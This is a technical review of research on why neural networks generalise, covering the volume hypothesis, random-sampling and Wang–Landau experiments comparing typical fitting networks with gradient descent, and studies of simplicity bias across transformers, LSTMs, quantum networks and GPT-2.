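The volume hypothesis holds that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the space. The alternative explanation for why a trained network does well on new data is that such settings are rare but training finds them. Researchers can test the hypothesis without a complexity score by grouping networks according to their accuracy or loss. This avoids the difficulties of LZ complexity and CSR, but provides only indirect evidence about simplicity.

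Let g(A, Q) be the volume of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. If the weights are uniformly distributed, dividing g(A, Q) by the total volume gives the sum of P(f) over all functions with those two accuracies. This coarse-grains functions by accuracy, as P(K) does by complexity. Holding A at 100% gives a curve over Q, which is the posterior over functions under random sampling, grouped by test accuracy. The curve peaks at the test accuracy of a typical network that fits the training data.

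How much the hypothesis explains depends on what counts as generalising well. If typical networks that fit the training data only beat chance, the architecture is somewhat biased towards functions that generalise. If they generalise as well as trained networks, the training method hardly matters.

### Guess-and-check

The most direct test is guess-and-check. A program draws all the weights at random, keeps the network if it labels every training example correctly, and otherwise draws again. The accepted networks are a fair sample of those that fit, so their average test accuracy needs no correction. The fraction of draws that fit also estimates the marginal likelihood, without the Gaussian-process approximation.

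The volume hypothesis comes from *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, a 2023 conference paper by Chiang, Ni and colleagues. They found that with small training sets, guess-and-check gave test accuracy comparable to SGD's. For larger runs, with ten classes and up to 1,000 examples, they used other gradient-free methods, including pattern search, which tries small changes to the weights and keeps those that lower the loss. The larger runs are evidence that networks can generalise without gradients, but they do not measure volume, because a search that improves its weights step by step does not sample evenly from the weights that fit the training data.

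Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the close match between guess-and-check and SGD to a poor choice of initial weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights that large produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradients nearly vanish as soon as every label is correct, and SGD stops improving. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with LeNet, a small convolutional network, and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 networks that fit the images for each method. With the original initial weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With standard initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guess-and-check hardly changed, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network does not change any label it predicts.

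They also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted all 16 images, but further training raised their mean test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. The best networks must therefore occupy a small part of the weight space that fits the training images, which is evidence against the claim that a typical network that fits them generalises as well as a trained one. Still, 82.8% is far above the 50% expected from guessing, so the architecture accounts for much of the generalisation.

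Guess-and-check soon becomes impractical as the training set grows. Coin tosses would correctly label 16 two-class examples once in 65,536 tries on average, and 32 examples once in 4.3 billion. With ten classes, random guessing would take an average of 10^30 tries to label 30 examples correctly. Peleg and Hein therefore used only two classes, and their main experiments stop at 32 images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10.

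For the easy pair of 0 and 7, they did reach 128 images, which coin tosses would take about 3 × 10^38 tries to label correctly. Even 10^15 draws would be enough only if random weights fitted these labels about 10^23 times as often as coin tosses. This is strong evidence that P(f) favours the correct labelling, though a crude feature may be enough to separate these two digits.

Widening the networks improved SGD but barely changed the accuracy of random networks or their chance of fitting. Chiang and colleagues had concluded that random networks improve with width, because they compared networks with similar loss. Multiplying a ReLU network's weights by a constant changes its loss but not the labels it predicts, so both groups divided the outputs by a measure of scale before computing the loss. At a given loss, wider random networks did better under Chiang and colleagues' measure, which is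 based on the size of the weights, but worse under Peleg and Hein's, which is based on how steeply the output changes with the input. Average accuracy over all fitting networks, which barely changed with width, does not depend on the choice of measure.

### The Wang–Landau algorithm

For larger training sets, networks that fit the data are too rare to find by drawing weights independently. Even a perceptron with 100 weights, each −1 or +1, has about 1.3 × 10^30 settings, and visiting them all at one per nanosecond would take more than 10^13 years (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024, *Density of states in neural networks*).

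The Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists introduced in 2001 to count the states of a system at each energy, uses a random walk that spends equal time at rare and common levels. Suppose one accuracy level of a neural network contains a million weight settings and another contains a thousand. An ordinary random walk spends a thousand times as long at the first level. If the walk always accepts a move from the common level to the rare one, but accepts the reverse move only once in a thousand attempts, it spends equal time at both.

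Choosing these acceptance rates requires knowing the sizes of the levels, which are what the researcher wants to find. The algorithm starts with a guess and corrects it along the way:

1. Set the estimate of g(A, Q) to 1 for every pair of accuracies. Set a correction factor f to about 2.718, so that its natural logarithm is 1.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
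3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio exceeds 1. Otherwise keep the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair of accuracies by f, and add one to its count of visits.
5. When even the least-visited pair has, say, 80% of the average number of visits, clear the counts, replace f by its square root and continue.
6. Stop when f is very close to 1.

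At first, each visit to a level makes the walk much less likely to return there, which pushes it towards levels it has not visited. Later the corrections shrink and the estimates settle. If the estimate for some level is still too low, the walk visits that level too often, and each visit raises the estimate.

This gives the relative sizes of the levels. If the walk covers every level, the sizes must add up to 2^N for N binary weights, which fixes their absolute values. Mele and colleagues did this for training error but did not record test accuracy, so their results don't show how much of weight space generalises.

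### Typical fitting networks compared with gradient descent

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* applies the algorithm to training and test accuracy together. It uses three convolutional networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each set to −1 or +1, and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Even the smallest network has about 10^22,866 possible weight settings.

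To make the calculation feasible, the researchers considered only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a window about ten percentage points wide. They placed the window around the peak after trial runs. Four or six walkers, each on its own graphics processor, explored overlapping parts of the window and periodically swapped networks. With 300 or 600 images, a run took 11 to 27 days. Because the walks did not cover all accuracies, they show how networks that fit the training data are distributed within the window, but not what share of all networks fit the data.

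The table gives the test accuracy of a typical fitting network and of gradient descent for the base model, the smallest of the three.

| Training images | MNIST: typical fitting network | MNIST: gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST: typical fitting network | Fashion-MNIST: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

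Even with three images per class, typical fitting networks score above the 10% expected from guessing, but they never match gradient descent. The curves fall steeply on both sides of the peak, so a randomly chosen fitting network would almost certainly score close to the typical value.

The gap narrows from 30 to 13.5 percentage points on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* concludes that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training set grows. For the deeper network on MNIST, however, the gap widens from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. The reported spread of that network's trained accuracies is four to six points, so the widening may be noise.

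Measuring the gap in percentage points makes the case for a shrinking advantage look stronger than it is, because two accuracies that both approach 100% must converge. On MNIST, the typical fitting network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by this measure the advantage of gradient descent grew. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. It also fell on MNIST when the researchers trained the base model with SGD, which did worse than full gradient descent. The claim that the advantage shrinks is therefore well supported for Fashion-MNIST, but for MNIST it depends on the measure and the training method.

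Some convergence is inevitable, whatever caused the initial difference. More examples rule out more of the inaccurate functions, so the typical network that fits them must improve.

These results come from networks with binary weights. Gradient descent can't train such weights directly, so the researchers used BinaryConnect, which stores a real number for each binary weight and adjusts that number instead. The figures may not carry over to ordinary networks with continuous weights.

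### Experiments in which random networks do better

Other studies have found that typical networks generalise better than trained ones. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used the Wang–Landau algorithm on networks with three or four hidden layers of six or eight units. The task was to separate two interleaved spirals of points in a plane, with 40 training points. In this literature, entropy means the logarithm of a region's volume in weight space, so high-entropy networks are the typical ones. At the same training loss, typical networks scored 83 to 87% on new points, while those trained with Adam scored 71 to 78%.

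*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to larger networks, with up to a million parameters. It treats each weight as the position of a particle on a line and combines Wang–Landau sampling with molecular dynamics, a technique for simulating the motion of atoms. As Zhang had suggested in 2022, using the slope of the loss to guide the motion makes the exploration more efficient than proposing changes blindly. The published version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), reports that high-entropy networks generally outperformed those reached by SGD and similar methods. The advantage was larger in narrower networks and, according to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, disappeared in one of the examples once the network was wide enough.

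*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* attributes the disagreement to the size of the training sets, which were tiny in Peleg and Hein's experiments and much larger in those of Yang and colleagues. The trend in its own results supports this explanation, but gradient descent was still ahead in every case at 600 images. The spiral experiment also fits the explanation poorly, since typical networks did better there with only 40 training points. Forty points may be plenty for a task with two coordinates, in which case what matters is the amount of data relative to the difficulty of the task.

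The quality of the training is another possible explanation. In the spiral experiment, extending training from 2,000 to 5,000 passes through the data raised the trained networks' accuracy by two to four points, so they may not have reached their best accuracy. Training quality can make a large difference. In Peleg and Hein's correction to the first guess-and-check results, better initial weights turned a near tie into a lead of more than 13 points for SGD.

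Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, give an equation that separates volume from the contribution of training. For two regions of weight space, R₁ and R₂, that both fit the training data,

log [P(training ends in R₁) / P(training ends in R₂)] = log [volume of R₁ / volume of R₂] + log [density in R₁ / density in R₂]

Volume here means probability under the initial distribution of weights. Density is the average factor by which training raises or lowers the probability of settings in the region. If training sampled the fitting weights exactly in proportion to their initial probability, the last term would be zero. Scherlis and Belrose think this version of the hypothesis is probably false for real networks. They propose a weaker version, which only requires the volume term to be larger than the density term.

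Even the weaker version appears to fail for some regions. Consider networks that fit 30 MNIST training images. Let R₁ contain those that score about 59% on MNIST, and R₂ those that score about 28%. If the curve keeps falling beyond the measured window, the volume term must strongly favour R₂. Gradient descent still ends near R₁, so the density term must outweigh the volume term. For networks that do as well as those in the study by Yang and colleagues, the two terms could favour the same region.

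### The volume around one trained network

Scherlis and Belrose also developed a method for networks far too large for a Wang–Landau walk. It estimates local volume, the probability that random initial weights would fall in a region around a trained network where the network's behaviour barely changes. They measure the change in behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and altered networks' output probabilities. In their experiments, the cutoff is usually an average divergence of 0.01 nats.

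The program picks a random direction in weight space and moves that way from the trained weights until the divergence reaches the cutoff. If r is the distance it travels and n is the number of weights, the volume is proportional to the average of r^n over all directions. This formula counts only points that can be reached in a straight line from the trained weights before the divergence crosses the cutoff. If the initial distribution is Gaussian, the program also multiplies the contribution of each point along the line by its probability density.

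The average is correct in principle, but a feasible sample nearly always underestimates it. For example, if an ellipse extends 100 units from its centre in one direction and 1 unit at right angles, the average of r² over all directions is 100, but r² is only about 2 in a direction halfway between the two axes. Most of the average comes from a few directions near the long axis, which a small sample is likely to miss. In a network with a million weights, a direction in which r is 1% longer contributes about 10^4,321 times as much.

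Importance sampling reduces this problem. The program more often chooses directions along which the network's behaviour changes slowly, then divides each sample's contribution by a factor that corrects for this. For the ellipse, stretching the sampling distribution in exactly the right proportions would make every sample give the true area. For large networks, Scherlis and Belrose estimate the proportions from quantities that the Adam optimiser records during training.

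The correction made the estimates larger, and larger estimates are almost certainly more accurate. The uncorrected average equals the true value in expectation and cannot be negative, so the chance that an estimate is at least 10^m times the true value is at most 10^−m. No comparable limit applies to estimates that are too low. Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close their values are to the truth, so each is best read as a lower bound.

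For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated a probability of about one in 10^360,000,000, or nearly 12 factors of ten for each parameter. This is not an estimate of P(f), even allowing for the tolerance, because other regions of weight space can produce the same behaviour. For example, reordering the units in a hidden layer of 200, along with their connections, gives about 10^375 equivalent settings. That factor is negligible compared with the likely error in the Pythia estimate.

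Local volume fell as Pythia trained. To compare networks that generalise differently, the researchers trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10. They "poisoned" one by also training it to do badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still fitted the ordinary training data but generalised worse and ended with a smaller local volume. Its volume was the larger of the two for much of training, but the order reversed after about 30,000 steps, when the networks' losses on new images also began to diverge sharply.

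The poisoned network's smaller volume fits the volume hypothesis, but it may reflect the extra wrong answers that network had to learn. It does not show that every poorly generalising solution has a small volume. The comparison is also risky because both estimates are lower bounds, and the poisoned network's could be further below its true value. The order was the same with and without importance sampling, which makes such an error less likely but does not rule it out.

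### From volume to simplicity

None of these experiments measured the complexity of the functions it found, so concluding that simple functions fill the fitting region also requires assuming that the functions that generalise are the simple ones. Berchenko, a co-author of *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, argues in the opposite direction, from simplicity bias to volume.

Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, proves a version of this for random formulas. A formula is a tree whose branching points are ANDs and ORs and whose ends are inputs or their negations. A program draws large trees at random until one fits the training data, which is guess-and-check with formulas in place of networks. Let n be the number of inputs and L the number of ANDs and ORs in the smallest tree that computes the target f. An earlier theorem says that a random tree computes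 f with probability at least

P(f) ≥ ¼ × (1/8n)^L

By the same reasoning as for the marginal likelihood, among trees that fit s random examples, the fraction that agree with f on no more than 75% of inputs is, on average, at most 0.75^s / P(f). With 100 input variables and L = 3, 91 examples are enough to bring this bound below 1%, although there are 2^100 possible inputs. Each additional AND or OR in the target raises the number of examples needed by about 23.

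*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* treats the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. Simplicity bias gives a simple target a high P(f), and a high P(f) leaves little room for inaccurate functions once there are enough examples. The paper calls volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation, because whether weights generalise depends on the correct answers for new inputs. If we reversed all the test labels, the same weights would fill the same volume, but those that had generalised well would now generalise badly.

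In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove a similar result for ReLU networks with continuous weights. They assume that a small network can compute the target and ask how much of a larger network's weight space does the same. Suppose the small network has five units per layer and the large one has 100. Five units in each layer of the large network can copy the small one, while strongly negative threshold terms keep the other 95 at zero. The weights leading out of those 95 units then have no effect, so 9,500 of the 10,000 weights in a typical layer can take any value. The other 500 weights and the 100 threshold terms must stay within narrow ranges, so this region of weight space has a small but positive volume.

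Inaccurate networks may start with far more volume, but each additional example removes a fixed fraction of it. Madhow and Wang show that the error of a randomly chosen fitting network is, with high probability, at most about

wdWD / n

where w and d are the width and depth of the small network, W and D those of the large one, and n is now the number of examples. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Madhow and Wang extend the result to training sets with some wrong labels. If the small network has two layers and the large one ten, the product is 10,000, so the guarantee says nothing about experiments with 16 or 600 images. It also becomes weaker as the large network gets wider, whereas trained networks often improve.

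In both proofs, the measure of simplicity matches the way the functions are built. Berchenko draws random trees of ANDs and ORs and measures a function's complexity by how many ANDs and ORs it needs. Madhow and Wang measure the target function by the size of a ReLU network that represents it. Parity has a short description in words but needs a large AND/OR tree, so Berchenko's theorem guarantees it only a tiny probability. The proofs therefore support a bias towards functions that are simple for the system studied, and a separate measurement is needed to tell whether those functions are also simple by another score.

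The inference from volume to simplicity is even weaker, because the second step of Berchenko's argument works for any target with a high P(f), however complex. For example, Dingle and colleagues' random-table map was strongly biased towards outputs that were no simpler than the rest. If those outputs were the targets, guess-and-check would generalise well without any simplicity bias.

Peleg and Hein found that random networks with more layers were less likely to fit the training data. They took this as a sign that deeper networks produce more complex functions, but it could also mean that deeper networks produce simpler ones. The training sets contained equal numbers of both classes, so a network that gives every image the same label can never fit them. Berchenko shows that a ReLU network of fixed width, without threshold terms, almost always becomes constant as its depth grows without limit.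 Mingard, Skalse and colleagues' theorem on very wide networks also predicts more unbalanced labels with each additional layer. Counting how often the random networks gave nearly all images the same label would help to decide between the two explanations.

Scherlis and Belrose interpret the negative logarithm of local volume as the amount of information in the network. This interpretation has a sound basis in coding theory, but under it a smaller volume means greater complexity by definition, so using it to test simplicity bias is circular, as it is with any score defined by probability.

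Berchenko also argues that simplicity bias does not depend on the optimiser, because he says gradient descent and guess-and-check lead to the same distribution of functions in very wide networks. That holds when training changes only the last layer, but the two distributions generally differ when it changes every layer. Peleg and Hein's 13-point gap is a more practical objection. A bias in P(f) can explain why random networks that fit the training data beat chance, but SGD's further advantage must come from something in the training.

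A Wang–Landau walk could measure simplicity bias if it grouped networks by a complexity score instead of test accuracy. For seven-input Boolean functions, a walk over LZ scores could reach the low scores that 10^8 independent draws miss at large weight scales, so P(K) could be measured there instead of extrapolated with a straight line. A second walk over randomly chosen output strings could estimate how many functions have each score. Dividing P(K) by that number would give the average P(f) at every score both walks reached. The main difficulty would be moving between scores, since a small change in the weights of a chaotic network can alter many outputs at once.

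## Transformers and other architectures

Nearly all the measurements of P(f) and P(K) so far come from fully connected networks, in which each unit receives a signal from every unit in the previous layer. Studies of other designs show that much of the bias depends on the architecture. These studies also score complexity in different ways, and most measure P(K) or just its average, so "more biased" can mean different things in different papers.

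### Random transformers and LSTMs

Transformers, the design behind current language models, use attention, in which each position in a sequence draws information from the others. An LSTM reads the sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) fed strings of bits to both kinds of network and recorded a single output bit for each string. They scored the resulting functions by sensitivity, the fraction of single-bit flips that change the output.

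Most of their results use 20-bit strings, though they tried lengths from 5 to 200 bits. For strings longer than 10 bits, they estimated each network's sensitivity from 10,000 random strings. The standard error of each estimate is at most 0.005, whatever the length. An LZ score would need the output for every possible input, or about a million outputs for 20 bits and 1.6 × 10^60 for 200 bits.

They drew the weights in four ways. Two produced large weights, drawn either uniformly between −10 and 10 or from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. The other two were standard initializations for training, which produce much smaller weights. For each combination of settings, they drew between 75 and 1,000 networks. With large weights, most transformers had very low sensitivity, while LSTMs had much higher sensitivity. With the standard initializations, both had low sensitivity, though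 it was somewhat lower in transformers.

Even the LSTMs with large weights were less sensitive than uniformly random functions, which have an average sensitivity of 1/2. With 20 bits there are about 10.5 million pairs of neighbouring inputs, and a random function gives each pair different labels with probability 1/2, so the standard deviation of its sensitivity is only 0.00015. By Chebyshev's inequality, fewer than three in a million functions have a sensitivity below 0.4, and the true share is far smaller. If half the functions drawn from a network had a sensitivity below 0.4, functions in that range would on average be at least 200,000 times more likely than under the uniform baseline. A few hundred draws can therefore show a strong bias in P(f), averaged over the functions of low sensitivity.

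Low sensitivity may still reflect only unbalanced labels. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that sensitivity correlated with label entropy, formula length and CSR across 200,000 networks with seven-bit inputs. These correlations don't rule out that explanation, because unbalanced labels lower all four scores.

With uniformly drawn large weights, adding layers made high sensitivity more likely in both transformers and LSTMs, but 12-layer transformers were still much less sensitive than one-layer LSTMs. Longer strings lowered average sensitivity for transformers and hardly changed it for LSTMs. The attention weights showed that each position in the transformers drew almost all its information from one other position. Earlier theorems show that transformers of this kind can compute only functions of low average sensitivity, which may explain the result.

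### Parity in a random LSTM

The same paper measures P(f) directly for one function, the parity of five bits. Among 10 million random two-layer LSTMs, about one in 30,000 computed it. Under the uniform baseline, the chance is about one in two billion, counting parity and its negation, so the LSTMs produced it roughly 70,000 times as often. None of 10 million random transformers computed parity, so their probability of doing so is below 3 × 10^−7 with 95% confidence. That is at least 100 times lower than for the LSTMs, though it could still be above the baseline.

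Which simple functions are likely depends on how the architecture computes. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, but an LSTM can compute it by storing one bit and flipping that bit each time it reads a 1. The LSTM's preference for parity therefore counts against simplicity bias if complexity is measured by sensitivity, but is an example of it if complexity is measured by the length of a step-by-step procedure. In 10^8 draws, fully connected networks did not produce even the string 1001 repeated eight times, which is the negated parity of the last two bits.

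### Trained transformers and LSTMs

Bhattamishra and colleagues tested whether the difference persists after training by training both architectures on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Sensitivity rose in both during training, but it was lower in the transformers once they had fitted the data. Random labels contain no rule to learn, so the difference must come from the networks and their training.

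The result did not hold for natural text. On two collections of film reviews, the researchers replaced single words at random and counted how often the predicted sentiment changed. Sensitivity again rose during training, but the transformers did not end up less sensitive than the LSTMs.

Transformers generalised well from 30,000 examples of the parity of four bits out of 40, which has a sensitivity of 0.1. LSTMs fitted the same examples perfectly but did little better than chance on new strings. LSTMs succeeded on the parity of all 40 bits, while transformers struggled. We would expect this pattern from a preference for low sensitivity, but Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the preference does not directly explain the transformers' success.

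### When a preference for simplicity prevents learning

In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers and LSTMs on bit strings in which noise had flipped some bits but left the labels unchanged. They then tested the networks on clean strings.

Noise in the inputs can make a simpler function the better predictor. Suppose the label is the AND of two bits and noise flips each bit with probability 30%. When the noisy input is 11, the original string was 11 with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so the best guess is 0, as it is for the other three strings. The constant function 0 is therefore the best predictor on noisy inputs, although it is wrong on a quarter of clean ones.

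Peters and colleagues derive the average effect of noise on the best predictor's sensitivity for uniformly random functions of many bits. The best predictor has a sensitivity of about 0.43 when noise flips 10% of the bits and 0.24 when it flips 30%, compared with 0.5 for the original function. For parity and the majority of an odd number of bits, the best predictor on noisy inputs is the function itself, so its sensitivity is unchanged. On several of these majority functions, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels.

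Transformers generally failed on 3,200 random functions that depended on five to eight bits. They came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but did badly on clean ones. Any learner that minimises its error on noisy strings will learn the wrong function, so this result is not yet evidence of a simplicity bias.

A further experiment by Peters and colleagues distinguishes between the two explanations. They chose a target for which a much less sensitive function was almost equally accurate on noisy strings. Transformers moved towards the less sensitive function, while LSTMs memorised the training data. When the training objective also rewarded high sensitivity, transformers could learn the target, but only if the reward had the right strength. (The abstract describes this term as a penalty on high sensitivity, but the formula has the opposite sign.) This is good evidence that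 trained transformers prefer low sensitivity, though it comes from one carefully chosen target and does not measure P(f).

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared fully connected networks with small GPT-type transformers. Each input had d bits, and the label was the parity of a hidden half of those bits. Transformers performed better with noisy examples, while fully connected networks performed better when d was large. Paren attributes both results to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers.

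Slow training explains at least some of the failures. With d = 18 and 80,000 examples, the transformer labelled 50.6% of its training examples correctly after 10,000 steps, but after 100,000 steps it reached 100% on both training and new examples. A bias in P(f) affects which function a network learns among those that fit the data, so it does not by itself explain why a network fails to fit the data. However, functions with a low P(f) may take longer to find.

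Paren defined complexity as d, the length of the input that carries the feature, and did not score the functions that the networks learned. The transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters as the fully connected networks and used different learning rates and regularisation, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of attention.

### Which components produce the bias

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) varied the components of random networks one at a time. Each network took two numbers between −1 and 1 and output one number. The researchers recorded its output at each point of a 64 by 64 grid, producing a greyscale picture of 4,096 pixels.

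They scored the pictures in three ways:

- The Fourier score breaks the picture into waves and averages their frequencies, weighted by strength. Two equally strong waves of frequency 1 and 3 score 2.
- The polynomial score does the same with polynomials of increasing order.
- The LZ score rounds the outputs to ten levels, reads the grid column by column and counts the patterns in the resulting sequence.

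The scores correlated closely, and reading the grid in a different order made little difference to the LZ score.

ReLU networks produced simple pictures at every depth and weight size. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations became much more complex as depth and weight size increased, as expected from the chaotic regime of tanh networks. Width had no effect.

Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every activation function. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within each layer to a standard size, removed the effect of weight size on complexity. Gating, which multiplies two signals together, raised complexity. Transformers combine residual connections and layer normalisation with attention, which also multiplies signals.

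The paper's conclusion that neural networks have no inherent simplicity bias holds for P(K), the probability of producing a function of complexity K, since some architectures typically produce complex functions. It does not follow for P(f), the probability of producing a particular function f. The Boolean tanh networks at weight scale 8 almost always produced complex functions, but individual simple functions were still much more likely than individual complex ones.

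The ReLU result also seems to conflict with the nearly flat P(K) of Boolean ReLU networks. The inputs probably explain the difference. Neighbouring grid points are only about 0.03 apart, so any function without sharp bends gives them almost the same output, whereas neighbouring Boolean inputs are a full unit apart. In the Boolean case, thresholding turns even a small change in the network's output into a change of label if the output crosses zero. Teney and colleagues also rescaled each score to the range they observed, so a "low" score is low relative to the most complex networks they tested.

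They built a network that adds up waves and gives every frequency equal weight, as a useful substitute for a uniform baseline, which they did not calculate. With random weights, the network produces images that look like white noise. When it was trained on some of the pixels of a photograph, it fitted those pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the rest were essentially random.

To test where trained networks store complexity, the researchers also trained networks to reproduce a detailed photograph, then shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. ReLU networks reverted to producing simple pictures. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations kept some of their complexity, so part of that complexity came from the size of the weights alone.

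### Activations that favour complex functions

If the activation controls the bias, a different activation should be able to reverse it. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use a program to search for the best activation for each task. The activation consists of straight segments between about 50 adjustable points. The program trains a network with the activation fixed, adjusts the points to improve accuracy on held-out data, without any reward for complexity, and repeats with new initial weights.

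The researchers scored the trained networks by total variation, which adds up the output's rises and falls along a straight line between two training examples. An output that rises steadily from 0 to 1 scores 1, and one that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 scores 2.

For image classification, the activation search that started from ReLU ended close to GELU, a smooth variant of it, and accuracy barely improved. But when the same networks had to predict the class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, irregular activations did better and the learned functions had higher total variation. Learned activations also helped on many of 16 tabular datasets. On modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, networks learned about ten times faster with learned activations than with ReLU.

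To check whether the complexity came from the architecture, the researchers changed the trained weights in random directions. For the most accurate model on an electricity dataset, nearby weights produced functions much more complex than the trained one, so complex functions dominated that region of weight space, and the score reflected this. The measurements can therefore detect the opposite of the usual result, at least for groups of functions.

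This is not evidence that individual complex functions are likelier than individual simple ones, because the uniform baseline also gives complex functions nearly every time. Showing a reversed bias in P(f) would require estimating how many functions the network can produce at each level of complexity.

### LZ complexity in quantum networks

A quantum neural network uses a quantum circuit with adjustable settings in place of some or all of the usual layers. LZ complexity is easy to apply to these networks because it requires only a list of binary outputs in a fixed order. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) plotted P(f) against LZ complexity for several ways of encoding the input bits in a circuit.

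Basis encoding turns each input string into its own quantum state, and all these states are equally distinct. The paper proves that a circuit with this encoding has no bias if it can express every function. Other encodings gave simple functions higher probability, though many of those functions also had unbalanced labels.

A less expressive circuit with basis encoding also appeared to have a simplicity bias. The paper calls this bias artificial because it arises from the circuit's inability to express some functions. Interpreting a plot of P(f) therefore requires checking which functions the network can express, since limited expressivity can look like a preference among functions.

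*Model selection in hybrid quantum neural networks* (Wadhwa, Bhowmick and colleagues, 2026) applies LZ complexity to transformers in which quantum circuits carry out part of the attention. These models classify images or generate molecules rather than compute Boolean functions, so the researchers replaced the output layer with a binary one, switched off masking and dropout, and fed in all 32 five-bit strings. They drew 100,000 sets of random weights for each model and measured the LZ complexity of the resulting functions.

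They summarised each distribution by the area under its cumulative curve. If the scores run from 0 to M, this area equals M minus the average score, so it measures only the mean of P(K). They also reported "expressivity", the fraction of draws that gave a distinct function. In the image experiment, the models with the largest areas had values near 0.06, or about 6,000 distinct functions. Uniform draws from the 4.3 billion possible functions would almost all be different. The name "expressivity" is misleading, because a low value can mean either that a model is able to express few functions or that it strongly prefers some of them.

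Models with simpler functions tended to classify CIFAR-10 images slightly better after training, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between area and test accuracy. The ten models with the largest areas scored about 47%, and the ten with the smallest scored about 45%. A purely classical model scored 47.5%, though its area was smaller than that of any of the ten largest-area models. The five-bit test also bypasses the original inputs and output layer, which affect a model's accuracy on images.

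Mingard and colleagues distinguish the question of why large networks generalise at all from the question of why some generalise slightly better than others. A gap of two percentage points between similar models concerns the second question, and a correlation found among such models is weak evidence about the first.

### How far the designs can be compared

| Study | Inputs on which functions are compared | Score | Uniform baseline | Weights |
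|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingard and colleagues, Boolean functions | All 128 seven-bit strings | LZ and others | Sampled, exact for the simplest functions | Random and trained |
| Bhattamishra and colleagues | Bit strings, sampled when longer than ten bits | Mainly sensitivity | Close to 1/2 | Random and trained |
| Peters and colleagues | Bit strings with and without noise | Sensitivity | Average derived for long strings | Trained |
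| Paren | Sampled bit strings | Length of the feature | None | Trained |
| *Neural Redshift* | 4,096 grid points | Fourier, polynomial, LZ | None, but a white-noise network for comparison | Random and trained |
| Teney and colleagues, 2025 | Lines between training examples | Total variation | None | Trained, and trained with random changes |
| *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* | Bit strings | LZ | Matched by one encoding | Random |
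| Wadhwa and colleagues | All 32 five-bit strings | LZ | Not reported | Random |

The inputs limit which differences a score can detect. A transformer that looks simple on random bit strings may not look simple on sentences, as the results on film reviews showed. A study without a uniform baseline can only compare architectures with one another, as with CSR on MNIST. Trained weights also reflect the data and the optimiser, so Paren's failures on long parities are hard to interpret.

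The most consistent finding across the studies is that the activation function and weight size change P(K) in Boolean networks, on the two-dimensional grid and in transformers. None of the studies supports a single ranking of functions by simplicity that holds for every architecture, and the LSTM's bias toward parity is strong evidence against one.

### Language models

*Neural Redshift* includes an experiment on the untrained 12-block version of GPT-2, which has about 124 million parameters. The researchers drew random weights 1,000 times, gave each resulting model one random token, and let it generate 100 more by always choosing the most probable next token. They then computed the LZ complexity of each sequence.

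The sequences were relatively simple. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so 100 tokens picked uniformly at random would all be different about 90% of the time, and any regular repetition is far from what random picking would produce. Replacing GELU activations with ReLU made the sequences simpler, while tanh, sine and SELU made them more complex. Larger scaling factors in layer normalisation also raised complexity. These effects match those in the small networks.

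The score applies to one generated sequence, whereas the model's function assigns a next token to every possible context. Part of the repetition may also come from GPT-2's design. GPT-2 uses the same embedding matrix to represent input tokens and to score candidates for the next one, and residual connections carry the current token forward, so an untrained copy may tend to repeat that token. This cannot be the whole explanation, because changing the activation function changed the result.

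The local volume estimates for the trained language model Pythia 31M do not involve a separate complexity score, and the film-review experiments used transformers with only one or two layers. Researchers could feasibly measure P(K) for a large untrained model by fixing a list of contexts, reducing the output to a binary choice and scoring the answers over many random draws, much as Wadhwa and colleagues did with five-bit strings. Measuring the trained counterpart, P_SGD(K|S), takes far more compute because each complete training run yields only one draw.
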